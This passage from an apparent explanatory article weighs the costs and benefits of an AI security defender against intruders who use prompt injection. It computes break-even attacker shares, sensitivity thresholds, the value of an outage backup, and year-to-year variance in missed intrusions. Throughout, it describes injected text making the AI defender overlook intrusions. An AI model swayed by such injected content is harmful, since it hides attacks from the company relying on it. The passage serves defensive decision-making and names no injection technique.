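| The same, with approval | 3.44 | $688,000 | $20,000 | $708,000 |
| The same, with approval and outages | 4.10 | $819,200 | $20,000 | $839,200 |

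A vendor's demonstration would normally match the second row, in which the AI defender saves the company $360,000 a year. The same product loses the company money in the last row, although its detection rate on ordinary evidence has not changed.

The company can also work out how many intruders would have to try injection before the AI stopped being worthwhile. If that share is q, the average miss rate is 0.08 + 0.368q, because each injection attempt adds 36.8 percentage points. Twenty intrusions at $200,000 each come to $4 million, so without approval or outages the two arrangements cost the same when

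4,000,000 × (0.08 + 0.368q) + 120,000 = 800,000.

This gives a break-even share of q = 0.245, or about 24%. With approval, the share rises to about 31%. With both approval and outages, it falls to about 22%.

The outage figures can also be used to estimate what a backup is worth. If the company kept enough practised staff to miss only 20% of intrusions during an outage, the total in the last row would fall from about $839,000 to about $719,000. That backup would be worth up to $120,000 a year to a company already committed to the AI defender. For a company still deciding whether to use one, the backup would have to cost less than about $81,000 a year for the AI defender to be cheaper than having no AI.

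### The objection that the figures are guesses

One could reasonably object that these dollar figures are guesswork, and that a manager who wanted to buy the product could pick numbers that justified it. Nobody knows how many intruders will try prompt injection next year, because public reports show that some attackers do but not how often. The cost of a missed intrusion is nearly as uncertain. In the British survey, the median cost businesses reported for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the 95th percentile was only £4,000, or £10,000 for medium and large businesses. But DSIT and Home Office statisticians warn that very expensive cybercrime incidents are rare, vary widely and are hard to measure in a survey of this size.

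The best way to test the guesses is to change one at a time and see when the decision changes. The table shows the results for the arrangement with approval and no outages, in which the AI defender comes out $92,000 ahead under the original guesses.

| Guess | Value used | Value at which the AI stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed intrusion | $200,000 | Below about $36,000 |
| Intruders who try injection | 25% | Above about 31% |
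| Injections that succeed | 40% | Above 50% |
| Intrusions missed without AI | 20% | Below about 17.7% |
| Intrusions missed with AI, no injection | 8% | Above about 10.6% |

The estimated cost of a missed intrusion could be wrong by a factor of five without changing the decision, although it is probably the number a board would argue about longest. In the arrangement with outages, the company misses more intrusions with AI than without it, so the AI is the worse choice whether a miss costs $20,000 or $20 million.

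The miss rates matter far more. A change from 8% to 10.6% is enough to reverse the decision, and a test with 100 attacks can't reliably distinguish those two rates. The company should therefore run more staged attacks, both with and without the AI, before commissioning a detailed study of what breaches cost.

The result depends on the share of intruders who try injection multiplied by the share of those who succeed. The company cannot know or control the first share, which may well rise once attackers learn that the company uses AI, but it can test and improve its resistance to injection. If better controls reduced the success rate from 40% to 10%, the AI defender would still come out $92,000 ahead even if every intruder tried injection.

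The average loss doesn't show how likely several intrusions are to succeed in the same year. Suppose the AI would have helped to catch all five injecting intruders if they hadn't used injections. If each intruder writes their own text, the chance that all five injections succeed is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they all copy one text that either works against this defender or doesn't, the chance is 40%. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a year with five hidden intrusions might bankrupt a company that could survive two. Such a company should set a limit on its losses in the worst plausible year as well as on its average loss, and might sensibly reject an AI defender that looks cheaper in the table.

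A year of use will not show whether the decision was right either. With 20 intrusions and a 20% miss rate, the number missed in a year commonly varies by about two in either direction. The expected benefit in the example is 0.56 fewer misses, which is far too small to detect against that variation. The company may also not yet have discovered some of the intrusions it missed.
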